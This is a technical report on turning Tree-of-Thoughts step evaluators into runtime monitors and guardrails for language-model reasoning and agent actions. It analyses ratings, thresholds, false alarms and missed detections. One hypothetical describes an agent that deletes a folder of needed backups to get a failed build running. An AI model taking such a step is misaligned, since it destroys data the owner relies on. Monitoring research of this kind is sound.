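# Tree-of-Thoughts step evaluators as runtime monitors of language-model reasoning and actions

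## Partial solutions, step ratings and runtime monitors

A step evaluator is a model, or a prompt given to a model, that reads unfinished work and rates it with a number or a label from a short list. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used one to steer a search. A language model proposed several ways to continue a problem, rated the results with labels such as "sure" or "impossible", and continued from the best. The same kind of rating can drive a runtime monitor, a procedure that reads a single piece of work as it unfolds and decides after each step whether to raise an alarm. Such monitors matter more now that language models work through long problems and operate software with little supervision, because someone who checks only the final result may learn of a mistake after it has done damage.

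### Chains of reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. No step in this process checks a whole line of argument. Some sampling methods keep several candidate texts at once, but Sharon (2026) notes in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that they compare the candidates by the likelihood of their tokens, not by their reasoning.

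Chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, has the model write intermediate steps before its answer. The model draws each step $z_i$ from a distribution that depends on the task $x$ and all earlier steps $z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}$, so an arithmetic error in the second step becomes a premise of the third.

A *step* here is a unit of work that an evaluator rates on its own. The designer chooses its size, which might be a couple of words in a crossword, a line of arithmetic, or a paragraph of planning. Yao and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the model can produce varied candidates and big enough that it can judge their prospects. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is usually too big to write coherently in one go. A *partial solution*, or state, is the task together with all the steps taken so far. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one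 complete sequence of steps from the task to the final output.

Newer models produce long chains of reasoning without special prompting because developers train them to. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning, a verification function checks the outcome, and training reinforces the patterns that earn reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as an improvement on training from human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open model trained this way, found that the model began to check and reconsider its earlier work during training, although nobody had programmed it to. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders. A run can therefore succeed despite a wrong step, since the model may catch the error some paragraphs later.

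### Agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts as well as reasons. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool may be a search engine, a code interpreter or a program that issues refunds. After each tool use, the agent receives an observation, such as a search result or an error message, and continues.

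*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out an early form of this loop. At time $t$ the agent chooses its next action based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains the observations and actions so far. ReAct added thoughts to the available actions. A thought is a passage of reasoning that is added to the context but doesn't affect the outside world, so it produces no observation. In the question-answering tests, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Typically, the model wrote a thought about what to find, ran a search, received the opening sentences of an article, and then wrote a thought about what those sentences implied.

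The difference between thoughts and actions matters for monitoring because a bad action can have effects that later reasoning cannot undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message. A bad thought only wastes some text, and the model may still correct it. Errors can also compound over a long run. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives this risk as a reason for extensive testing in isolated environments and for guardrails, meaning monitors that can block a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

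### Search through partial solutions

The idea of solving problems by rating partial solutions is much older than language models. In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first artificial-intelligence programs, including the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. They came to describe problem solving as movement through a *search tree*. The root is the problem as given, each node is a partial solution, and each branch is an operation that turns one into another.

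Such trees grow fast. With $B$ branches at every node, the tree has $B^D$ nodes at depth $D$. *Tree of Thoughts* includes the Game of 24, a children's puzzle, among its test problems. The player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six operations (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are up to 36 first steps. There are then up to 18 ways to combine two of the three remaining numbers, and up to 6 ways to combine the last two, which gives at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences. A computer can try them all, but it cannot try every sequence in a chess game or a mathematical proof, so the program must choose which branches to follow, guided by an estimate called a *heuristic*.

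Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and a language model has proposed five first steps.

| Candidate step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

All five steps are correct arithmetic, but two of them cannot lead to a solution. A search that keeps only one candidate needs a heuristic that ranks one of the other three first.

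Yao and colleagues distinguish three sources for the heuristic. People can program it, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or a system can learn it from data, as AlphaGo did for Go. They propose a third option, in which a language model reasons its way to an estimate in words, for instance by trying a few continuations or noticing that the remaining numbers are too small. They argue that this can be more flexible than programmed rules and can need fewer examples than a learned model. The estimate only has to be "approximately helpful for decision making".

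A heuristic in classical search estimates the remaining cost of reaching a goal, such as the distance left on a route. Sharon points out that the ratings in most Tree of Thoughts systems instead indicate how likely success looks. In the puzzle, all five partial solutions in the table are two operations from the end, so counting the operations left cannot separate the promising ones from the hopeless ones.

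### Runtime monitors

In another case, there is only one candidate instead of five. The model has written 4 + 9 = 13 and is about to continue. No one has asked for alternatives, and the only question is whether this step is acceptable.

The term "runtime monitor" comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks software while it runs. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where a trace is a record of what the system has done. The verdict may be true or false, or a probability that the system meets its requirement. Online monitoring reads the record as it grows, while offline monitoring reads it afterwards. Other ways of verifying software examine every possible execution of a system, which requires a precise model of it. A monitor needs only the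 execution it is checking, so it suits language models, whose inner workings nobody can yet model precisely.

Leucker and Schallhart also recommend at least three verdicts. In their scheme, a requirement is false once no continuation of the record could satisfy it, true once every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. A rating of "impossible" in the Game of 24 corresponds closely to their "false", but "sure" does not correspond to their "true". Despite its label, "sure" indicates only that a solution can still be reached. For example, 4, 4 and 10 can make 24, but a model that next writes 4 + 4 = 8 can no longer reach it.

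To turn a step evaluator into a monitor, a designer adds a rule for raising an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study one of the simplest such rules in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. After each step $t$, an evaluator returns a number $s_t$, with higher values meaning safer or more likely correct. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where $s_t$ falls below a fixed threshold $\lambda$. The operator decides separately how to respond, and may halt the run, call in a stronger checker, or ask a person.

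When the monitor checks actions, it also matters whether it receives a step before or after the agent carries it out. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates events that software only reports from operations that software holds back until the monitor returns a verdict. His example is an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, creating a checkpoint, applying a fix and sending an outside report. The monitor can act as a guardrail only if it receives the proposed fix while the software is holding it back, because once the agent has applied the fix, the monitor can still alert someone but cannot prevent the effect.

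### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can err by raising an alarm in a good run (a *false alarm*) or by staying silent through a bad one (a *missed detection*). False alarms interrupt useful work, while missed detections leave people with unwarranted confidence.

Both errors concern whole runs. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good runs in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is the share of bad runs in which it does so. If $y = 1$ marks a good run and $y = 0$ a bad one, then under the threshold rule of Schirmer and colleagues

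$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ for some } t \mid y = 1),$$

$$\text{detection rate} = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ for some } t \mid y = 0).$$

Much of the difficulty comes from the condition "for some $t$", because a single wrongly flagged step is enough to cause a false alarm for the whole run. If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of the steps in good runs, independently from step to step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step run is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but an error rate that looks small for one step can be intolerable for a run. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots, likewise counts a false alarm whenever the monitor fires at any time during a task that the robot goes on to complete.

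Raising $\lambda$ makes the monitor more sensitive, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Designers therefore often set a limit on the false alarm rate and look for the highest detection rate within it, which is how *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) frames the task. The monitor in *CURA* (2026) watches agents that operate a computer, using signs such as effort and changes on the screen instead of a step evaluator. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it raised them in 6.6% of good runs and caught 42.3% of failures, with half of those catches coming at least 31 steps before the run ended. This lead time has to be judged separately, because an alarm at the last step counts as much towards the detection rate as an earlier one.

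Neither rate means much without the other. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for repetitive patterns in the actions of a software-engineering agent. At a strict threshold, it gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. The full monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. But its alarms were right only 1.02 times as often as alarms placed at random. Most of the runs were failures, so a monitor that flagged nearly every run would also have had a high F1 score.

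The share of runs that fail also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on competition mathematics with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A hypothetical monitor with a 10% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate on both models would raise 90 false alarms and 80 correct ones in 1,000 runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, so fewer than half of its alarms would point to a real failure. In 1,000 runs of Mistral-7B, it would raise 26 false alarms and 592 correct ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be correct.

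All of these figures depend on what counts as a good run. In mathematics that usually means a correct final answer, which a run can reach despite faulty steps. Yao and colleagues read a sample of question-answering runs for *ReAct* and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 14% of the chain-of-thought runs that ended in a correct answer, compared with 6% of the successful ReAct runs. A monitor that flagged such a step would be right, but the scoring would count the flag as a false alarm.

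In the puzzle, the search has five candidates and succeeds if it keeps any of the three good ones, while the monitor can only rate the single step 4 + 9 = 13 and compare that rating with a threshold. What does a step evaluator gain and lose when it judges the one path taken instead of choosing among several? How good must its ratings be before an alarm is worth acting on?

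## How Tree of Thoughts rates a partial solution

In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to rate the results, with a different prompt for each job, rather than training a separate evaluator. They tried two ways of rating. With a *value prompt*, GPT-4 rates how promising a single partial solution is, while with a *vote prompt* it compares several and picks the best. A monitor has only one partial solution to rate, so the value prompt is the more natural starting point.

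### The value prompt

In the Game of 24, the value prompt is an instruction to judge whether the given numbers can reach 24 and label them "sure", "likely" or "impossible", followed by eight worked examples and the numbers to rate. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that rebuilds the method with GPT-4, reproduces the whole prompt. The example for 4, 4 and 10 works through 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, then 4 × 10 − 4 = 36, then (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, and ends with "sure". The example for 10, 10 and 11 shows two attempts, followed by a comment that the numbers are all too big and the label "impossible". GPT-4 imitates this pattern, writing out a few attempts and then a label on the last line, which is the only line the program reads.

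Yao and colleagues call the attempts *lookahead* because each one briefly simulates the next steps, and they describe remarks about size as common sense. They expect lookahead to help promote good states and common sense to help eliminate bad ones. Both also apply to crosswords, where a model can confirm that "hot_l" fits the clue "inn" by filling in an "e", and can rule out any entry that starts with "tzxc".

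How far a label can be trusted depends on how many numbers are left. Two numbers have at most six possible results, and the example for 11 and 12 lists four of them. Three numbers allow up to 108 sequences of operations, and the examples show at most three. A "sure" can therefore be based on an equation that reaches 24, but an "impossible" for three numbers is usually a guess, made without trying most of the sequences.

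"Likely" is weaker still. The prompt uses it when no attempt reaches 24 but the numbers seem to be in a reasonable range. One of its two examples is 5, 7 and 8, which cannot make 24. The other is 5, 6 and 6, which can, since 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. The sample solution in Princeton NLP's *Official Implementation of "Tree of Thoughts"*, the page that accompanies the original code, passes through 5, 6 and 6. The prompt therefore teaches the model to give the same label to an unsolvable state and a solvable one, so "likely" is best read as "undecided". The paper calls this label "maybe" in one place, an example of the inconsistent terminology that Sharon finds across research on the method.

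The evaluator also receives only the remaining numbers, without the steps that produced them, so it can't detect some errors. When Hugging Face asked GPT-4 to make 24 from 1, 1, 1 and 8 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 × 8 = 16, then 16 + 8 = 24. The last step reuses the 8 from the second step, but an evaluator that saw only the remaining number, 24, would have no evidence of this. Tree of Thoughts checks finished answers with a separate prompt that includes the original numbers, and the model judges whether the equation uses each of them exactly once. Until then, the evaluator judges whether the goal still seems reachable and doesn't check that the latest step was legal.

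### From labels to a score

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at this setting the same state can receive different labels on different occasions. They therefore drew three ratings for every state. According to Hugging Face, which cites the file for this game in the released code, the program counts 20 for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible", and adds them up:

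$$V(s) = 20\,n_{\text{sure}} + n_{\text{likely}} + 0.001\,n_{\text{impossible}}.$$

Three ratings with three possible labels allow only ten different totals.

| Total | "sure" | "likely" | "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40.001 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 21.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20.002 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.001 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.002 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
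| 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

States are ranked by their number of "sure" ratings, and the other labels only break ties. A state rated "impossible" twice and "sure" once scores 20.002, while a state rated "likely" three times scores 3. Any weight of 3 or more for "sure" would produce the same ranking. The totals give only an order, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a state is three times as promising as one that scores 20. Hugging Face calls the weights ad hoc. A notebook on the Wolfram cloud uses 0.1 instead of 0.001 for "impossible", which leaves the order of the ten possible totals unchanged.

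According to the notebook, the heavy weight on "sure" helps the search avoid missing a path to a solution. That makes sense when several paths are open, because following a useless one takes a few more model calls, while discarding the only good one can leave the puzzle unsolved. In a monitor, the same weighting would let one mistaken "sure" outweigh two correct warnings.

When the last line of a rating contains none of the three labels, the program adds nothing to the total, so an unreadable rating counts for slightly less than "impossible". This hardly matters in a search with other good candidates, but a monitor built on these totals could raise an alarm just because the evaluator formatted its output badly.

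### The vote prompt

Some tasks have no equivalent of checking whether numbers can make 24. Yao and colleagues' creative writing task, for example, gave the model four random sentences and asked for four coherent paragraphs, each ending in one of them. GPT-4 first wrote five plans. It then answered the vote prompt five times, each time analysing all the plans and naming the most promising one. The program kept the plan with the most votes, had the model write five passages from it, and chose among those in the same way.

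For a set of states $S$, each vote picks a winner $s^*$ and gives

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s^*, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one example from Hugging Face, the five plans received 1, 3, 0, 0 and 1 votes. The winning plan followed a single narrator throughout, and the coherence this would bring was a reason given in all three votes for it.

The results modestly favoured Tree of Thoughts. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its passages an average coherence score of 7.56 out of 10, compared with 6.93 for chain-of-thought prompting. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the other 38 pairs similarly coherent.

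Voting doesn't require the model to judge how good a plan is in absolute terms, but it always produces a winner, even from five bad plans. If $S$ contains only one state, that state wins every vote. A monitor therefore can't use a vote to assess a single path unless someone supplies an alternative to compare it with.

### Two ways to search

Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level. At step $t$, the program extends every state it has kept, collects the results in a set $S'_t$, rates them all, and keeps the $b$ states with the highest total:

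$$S_t = \underset{S \subset S'_t,\; |S| = b}{\arg\max} \sum_{s \in S} V(s).$$

The search sorts the candidates by rating and keeps the top $b$, which Yao and colleagues set to 5 for the Game of 24. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the search keeps five states even if the evaluator rates them all as hopeless, and it drops the sixth-best state even if that state is excellent.

Depth-first search follows one promising path as far as it can. Before entering a new state $s'$, the program compares the state's rating $V(s')$ with a threshold $v_{th}$. If the rating is higher, the search continues from that state. Otherwise the program *prunes* the state, abandoning it and everything that could follow from it, and goes back to the parent to try the next candidate.

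Pruning in depth-first search uses essentially the same test as the threshold rule for monitors, which raises an alarm when a rating falls below $\lambda$. It depends on the absolute level of a rating, unlike selection in breadth-first search. But depth-first search can still recover from a wrong pruning decision if another branch leads to a solution.

### The search for 1, 1, 1 and 8

Hugging Face printed every rating from a breadth-first search on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8, which make 24 as (1 + 1 + 1) × 8. GPT-4 proposed seven first steps. One was 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 8. Another was 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which combines two operations in one step and leaves 3 and 8. Only these two proposals can lead to 24.

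At this stage, the evaluator separated the solvable states from the dead ends perfectly. The state with 3 and 8 scored 60, the state with 1, 2 and 8 scored 21.001, and every dead end scored 0.003. But the evaluator came close to misjudging the state that scored 21.001, because its three ratings were one "sure", one "likely" and one "impossible", even though the state was solvable.

The trouble came at the third step, where several candidates had only the number 6 left. Nothing can turn a lone 6 into 24.

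| Numbers left | How the search got there | Can they make 24? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1 + 1 + 1 | Yes | 60 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 1 + 1 | Yes | 21.001 |
| 6 | 6 ÷ 1 | No | 40.001 |
| 6 | 8 − 2 | No | 20.002 |
| 6 | 1 × 6 | No | 0.003 |

No single threshold handles these states correctly, because it would have to be at most 21.001 to let 1, 2 and 8 through and above 40.001 to stop the 6 with that score.

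The evaluator received exactly the same input for all three totals for 6, so the difference between 0.003 and 40.001 came purely from random sampling. Of the nine ratings for a lone 6, three were "sure" and six were "impossible". None of the examples in the value prompt has a single number left, which may partly explain the wrong "sure" ratings. One line of ordinary code that compares the last number with 24 would have prevented them.

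The search still found a correct solution, ((1 + 1) + 1) × 8 = 24. Two other candidates at that step scored 60, and the search had room for five, so the bad states did not displace them. At the fourth step, GPT-4 had no legal way to continue from a lone 6, and some of its proposals used numbers from the example in its prompt. The program gives a score of zero to any state that reaches the fourth step without an answer, so these branches ended there.

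Hugging Face also ran depth-first searches on the same puzzle, with a threshold of 3 chosen after some experimentation. A state survives this threshold if it has at least one "sure" or three "likely" ratings. In one run, the state with 1, 2 and 8 scored 22 and survived. In another, it scored 2.001 and the search pruned it. However, GPT-4 had proposed the same step twice, and the second copy, which listed the numbers as 2, 1 and 8, scored 21.001. The search continued from that copy and solved the puzzle. A monitor with the same ratings and threshold would have raised a false alarm at this correct first step, and it would have had no duplicate to correct the error.

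More ratings would make the totals steadier but might not put these two states in the right order. Across all the printed runs, the solvable 1, 2 and 8 (in either order) received "sure" in 3 of 12 ratings, and the unsolvable 6 received it in 3 of 9. These are tiny samples from one puzzle, but they suggest that random variation was not the only problem.

The same ratings can also work well on a single path. The faulty chain-of-thought solution to this puzzle went from 1, 2 and 8 to 1 and 16, and then to 24 by reusing the 8. In the breadth-first search, states with these numbers scored 21.001, 0.003 and 60. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would have passed the first step and raised an alarm at the second, where the run went wrong. A monitor that checked only the last rating would have missed the error, because the final state had a perfect score.

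Monitoring also takes far fewer ratings than search. The breadth-first search rated 69 candidate states three times each, or 207 ratings in total. Rating a single path of three steps and an answer, again three times each, takes 12.

### Results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023, so the results describe GPT-4 as it was then, not what current models can do. They took 1,362 puzzles from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

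| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, $b = 1$ | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, $b = 5$ | 74% |

With $b = 1$, the search commits to a single path, as chain-of-thought prompting does, but chooses among several candidates at each step. This raised the success rate from 4% to 45%. The gain cannot be attributed entirely to the evaluator, because Tree of Thoughts also uses a different prompt to generate steps. Keeping five states instead of one added another 29 percentage points. A wider search can tolerate more ranking mistakes, because a good state only has to be among the top five.

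These percentages are approximate. When Princeton NLP later repeated the main experiment, the score was 69% instead of 74%, which the team attributes to randomness in GPT-4's output. A difference of that size is unsurprising with 100 puzzles.

About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step, which might be as short as "4 + 9". An accurate evaluator could have caught most failures at that point.

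To see how much the evaluator mattered, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time.

| Model that proposes steps | Model that rates states | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

The success rate fell by 10 percentage points with a weaker evaluator and by 43 with a weaker generator. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing good steps was the bottleneck in this game. The result is encouraging for search with a cheap evaluator, but it provides less evidence about monitoring, because the search kept five states at every level and so could make up for poor ratings.

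The method cost about $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that GPT-4 already handled well, a simple version with voting raised the score only from 86% to 90%.

### Crosswords and wrong pruning

The crossword experiment tested the use of ratings to decide when to abandon a partial solution, which is closer to what a monitor does. Each of the 20 puzzles was a five-by-five letter grid with five clues across and five down. GPT-4 proposed words and gave a confidence level for each, and a depth-first search filled in the most promising word first.

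To rate a partly filled grid, the program took each remaining clue, worked out which letters were already fixed, and asked GPT-4 whether any word could still fit. For the clue "To heap", the fixed letters might give the pattern "tm_s_". If GPT-4 answered "impossible" for any clue, the search pruned the grid. The search is therefore more likely to prune a grid wrongly when many clues remain, just as a false alarm is more likely over a longer run.

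The search stopped after 100 steps and gave the deepest grid it had explored as its answer.

| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree of Thoughts without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree of Thoughts, best grid it explored | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Pruning helped on the whole. Without it, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, presumably because the search spent many of its 100 steps in hopeless parts of the tree. But Yao and colleagues found that the evaluator also rejected good grids, sometimes calling a word "impossible" even when the crossword was already solved. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

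Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution in 4 of the 20 puzzles but gave only one of those solutions as its answer. The version with pruning could not solve three of those four puzzles within 100 steps. An evaluator can thus improve a search's average result while preventing it from solving some puzzles. If the evaluator were used as a monitor, rating a solved crossword as impossible would be a false alarm.

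Yao and colleagues suggest letting the model look up words it does not know. That would address the cause of the "agend" error, whereas asking the same model again probably would not.

### Finer ratings

Later work tried to get more information from the evaluator than a few labels. One option is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the words "sure", "likely" and "impossible". These probabilities vary continuously, so they can distinguish states that would receive the same label, and they do not depend on a few random samples.

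*Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) builds on this idea. It assumes that every state has a hidden true value and treats a label drawn from the model's probabilities as a noisy measurement of that value. The problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty about the current situation. At each point, the planner can continue from the current state, return to an earlier one, or request a different next step. An existing planning algorithm searches the more promising branches for longer.

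With GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator and a version of GPT-3.5 as generator, this approach solved 89.4% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles. The comparison with 74% is loose, because Liu used a newer evaluator and a search that could run for up to an hour per puzzle. A probability read in this way is finer than a label, and producing a single token needed little computation. However, the evaluator had to judge without first working through any equations, as the original value prompt allowed. Liu adds that such probabilities are meaningful only in models with billions of parameters, unless developers train smaller ones specially.

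Another option is to measure how much repeated ratings disagree. Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, sampled 20 times at a range of temperatures and used the variance of the resulting values as an uncertainty score $u$. Their breadth-first search ranks states by $v/u$, the value divided by the uncertainty. Their depth-first search has two thresholds, and continues only if the value is high enough and the uncertainty is low enough:

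$$v > v_{th} \quad \text{and} \quad u < u_{th}.$$

With the open model Llama 2 70B, the success rate on the Game of 24 rose from 56% to 65% with $b = 5$, and from 37% to 42% with $b = 1$. Five samples gave 61%, and increasing the samples from 20 to 100 brought no further gain.

The two thresholds are easier to justify than the ratio, because dividing by the variance can rank a state with consistently middling ratings above one with much higher ratings. Suppose the labels "sure", "likely" and "impossible" have the values 20, 1 and 0.001. A state with 19 "likely" ratings and one "impossible" has an average of about 0.95 and a variance of about 0.047, so its ratio is about 20. A state with 19 "sure" ratings and one "likely" has an average of 19.05 and a variance of about 17, so its ratio is about 1.1. The ratio is also undefined when all ratings agree, since the variance is then zero. Separate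 thresholds avoid both problems and carry over directly to a monitor, which could treat strong disagreement among ratings as a reason for a closer check.

### Cheaper searches

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, asked how much branching a search needs. They define $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$ as the average number of further steps the best possible search would take to reach the goal from state $x$. A program that had this number for every state would need to store only one state, $x^*$. It would generate a continuation $g$, move to $g$ if $\mathrm{OPT}(g) < \mathrm{OPT}(x^*)$, and otherwise discard $g$ and try again from $x^*$. They prove that no other strategy reaches the goal in fewer steps on average. The resulting tree is a single path with discarded attempts hanging off it, which explains the name.

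One of their examples shows the value of backtracking. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, and each step has a 50% chance of leading into a dead end. A single run succeeds with probability $1/2^n$, about one in a thousand for ten steps. A search that recognises dead ends and retries needs two attempts per step on average, or 20 for ten steps. An evaluator that only monitors a run could stop it at a dead end and save the remaining computation, but the run would still fail.

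In practice, nobody knows $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$, so the experiments used GPT-4's own judgement of how likely a state was to lead to a correct answer. Because one wrong rating could keep the strict rule in a bad part of the tree, the program picked its next state at random from all those it had seen, with well-rated states much more likely to be chosen. On the Game of 24, it solved 81% of the puzzles using 15,300 tokens on average, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. The 81% counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs solved it. On crosswords, it solved 3 of 20 puzzles (15%), while a version of Tree of Thoughts with a similar budget solved 1 (5%).

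Azarmehr and colleagues also studied errors in the estimates. If the errors are random and independent, the program can average repeated estimates, and the work needed to reach the goal grows only polynomially in $\mathrm{OPT}$. If the errors are systematic and fall in the worst possible places, the work can grow exponentially, even when every estimate is within a fixed percentage of the truth. Tree of Thoughts had both kinds of error. The jump from 0.003 to 40.001 for a lone 6 was largely random, and more samples would have reduced it. GPT-4 rejected "agend" because of a gap in its vocabulary, and averaging more samples would not correct that error.

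## What a step rating can measure

In Tree of Thoughts, the label "impossible" means GPT-4 found no way to reach 24 from the remaining numbers. A low rating from another evaluator might mean that a step contains a mistake, that the model will probably fail, that the step achieved nothing, or that an action would do damage. A step can do well on some of these and badly on others, so the designer of a monitor has to know which one the evaluator estimates.

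### Five quantities

Let $x$ be the task, $z_t$ the step at time $t$, and $z_{\le t}$ all steps up to and including that one.

Step $z_t$ is *valid* if it follows from the task and the earlier steps by accepted rules, such as those of arithmetic or logic. For a tool call, the nearest equivalent is that the tool exists and can run with the given arguments.

*Viability* is a property of the partial solution that the step leaves behind:

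$$\text{viable}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some continuation of } (x, z_{\le t}) \text{ reaches a correct result,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A run that has lost viability cannot regain it, because if a later state could still lead to a correct result, then so could every earlier state on the same path.

*Success probability* also depends on who continues the work. For a model $\mu$ it is

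$$Q_\mu(t) = P(\text{correct result} \mid x, z_{\le t}, \text{ and } \mu \text{ writes the rest}).$$

*Progress* is the change in this probability across one step:

$$A_\mu(t) = Q_\mu(t) - Q_\mu(t-1).$$

*Harm* depends on rules that may be unrelated to solving the task. In this report, a step is harmful if it causes an effect the operator has ruled out or if the agent lacks permission to take it.

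The puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 shows how the first four quantities differ. Suppose a model solves it in 30% of all attempts, and in 50% of attempts that have reached 4, 4 and 10. The rest of the table follows from these two invented percentages and the rules.

| Step | Numbers left | Valid? | Viable? | Success probability | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | +0.20 |
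| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Yes | No | 0 | −0.30 |
| Restating the puzzle | 4, 9, 10, 13 | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |

After 4 + 9 = 13, the two 13s can only make 26, 169, 0 or 1, and none of these combines with 10 to give 24. Combining 10 with one 13 first doesn't lead to 24 either.

Success probability can differ widely between two players in the same viable state. From 4, 4 and 10 there are 108 ways to finish, and only two make 24, by subtracting either 4 from 10 and multiplying the result by the other 4. A player who picks operations at random therefore succeeds less than 2% of the time, while a program that tries every sequence always succeeds.

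Suppose the model writes 13 − 9 = 5, then "wait, 13 − 9 = 4", and goes on to solve the puzzle. The first step is invalid, but if the model reliably corrects such errors, that step barely lowers its probability of success.

Repair also affects how useful viability is to a monitor. In Tree of Thoughts a path is fixed, so having 10, 13 and 13 left is a dead end unless the search returns to an earlier state. A model that reasons in free text can write "let me start again" at almost any point, so nearly every partial solution is viable as long as the model has room to continue. The monitor then has to estimate how likely the model is to recover. This doesn't hold for actions that can't be undone.

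A step can greatly advance a task and still cause harm. For example, an agent trying to get a failed software build running again might find that the disk is full and delete a folder of backups. The command is valid, and it might raise the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.95, more than any other step in the run. It would still be the worst step if the owner needs those backups.

### Human labels

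A process reward model is a model that developers train to score each step of a run. In the common design, people or programs first give each step a label $y_t$ of 1 or 0. The model then learns to output a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$-\sum_t \left[ y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \right].$$

This loss is lowest when $r_t$ equals the probability that the label is 1, so the score comes to estimate whatever the labels record.

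In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition mathematics problems, and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contain only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

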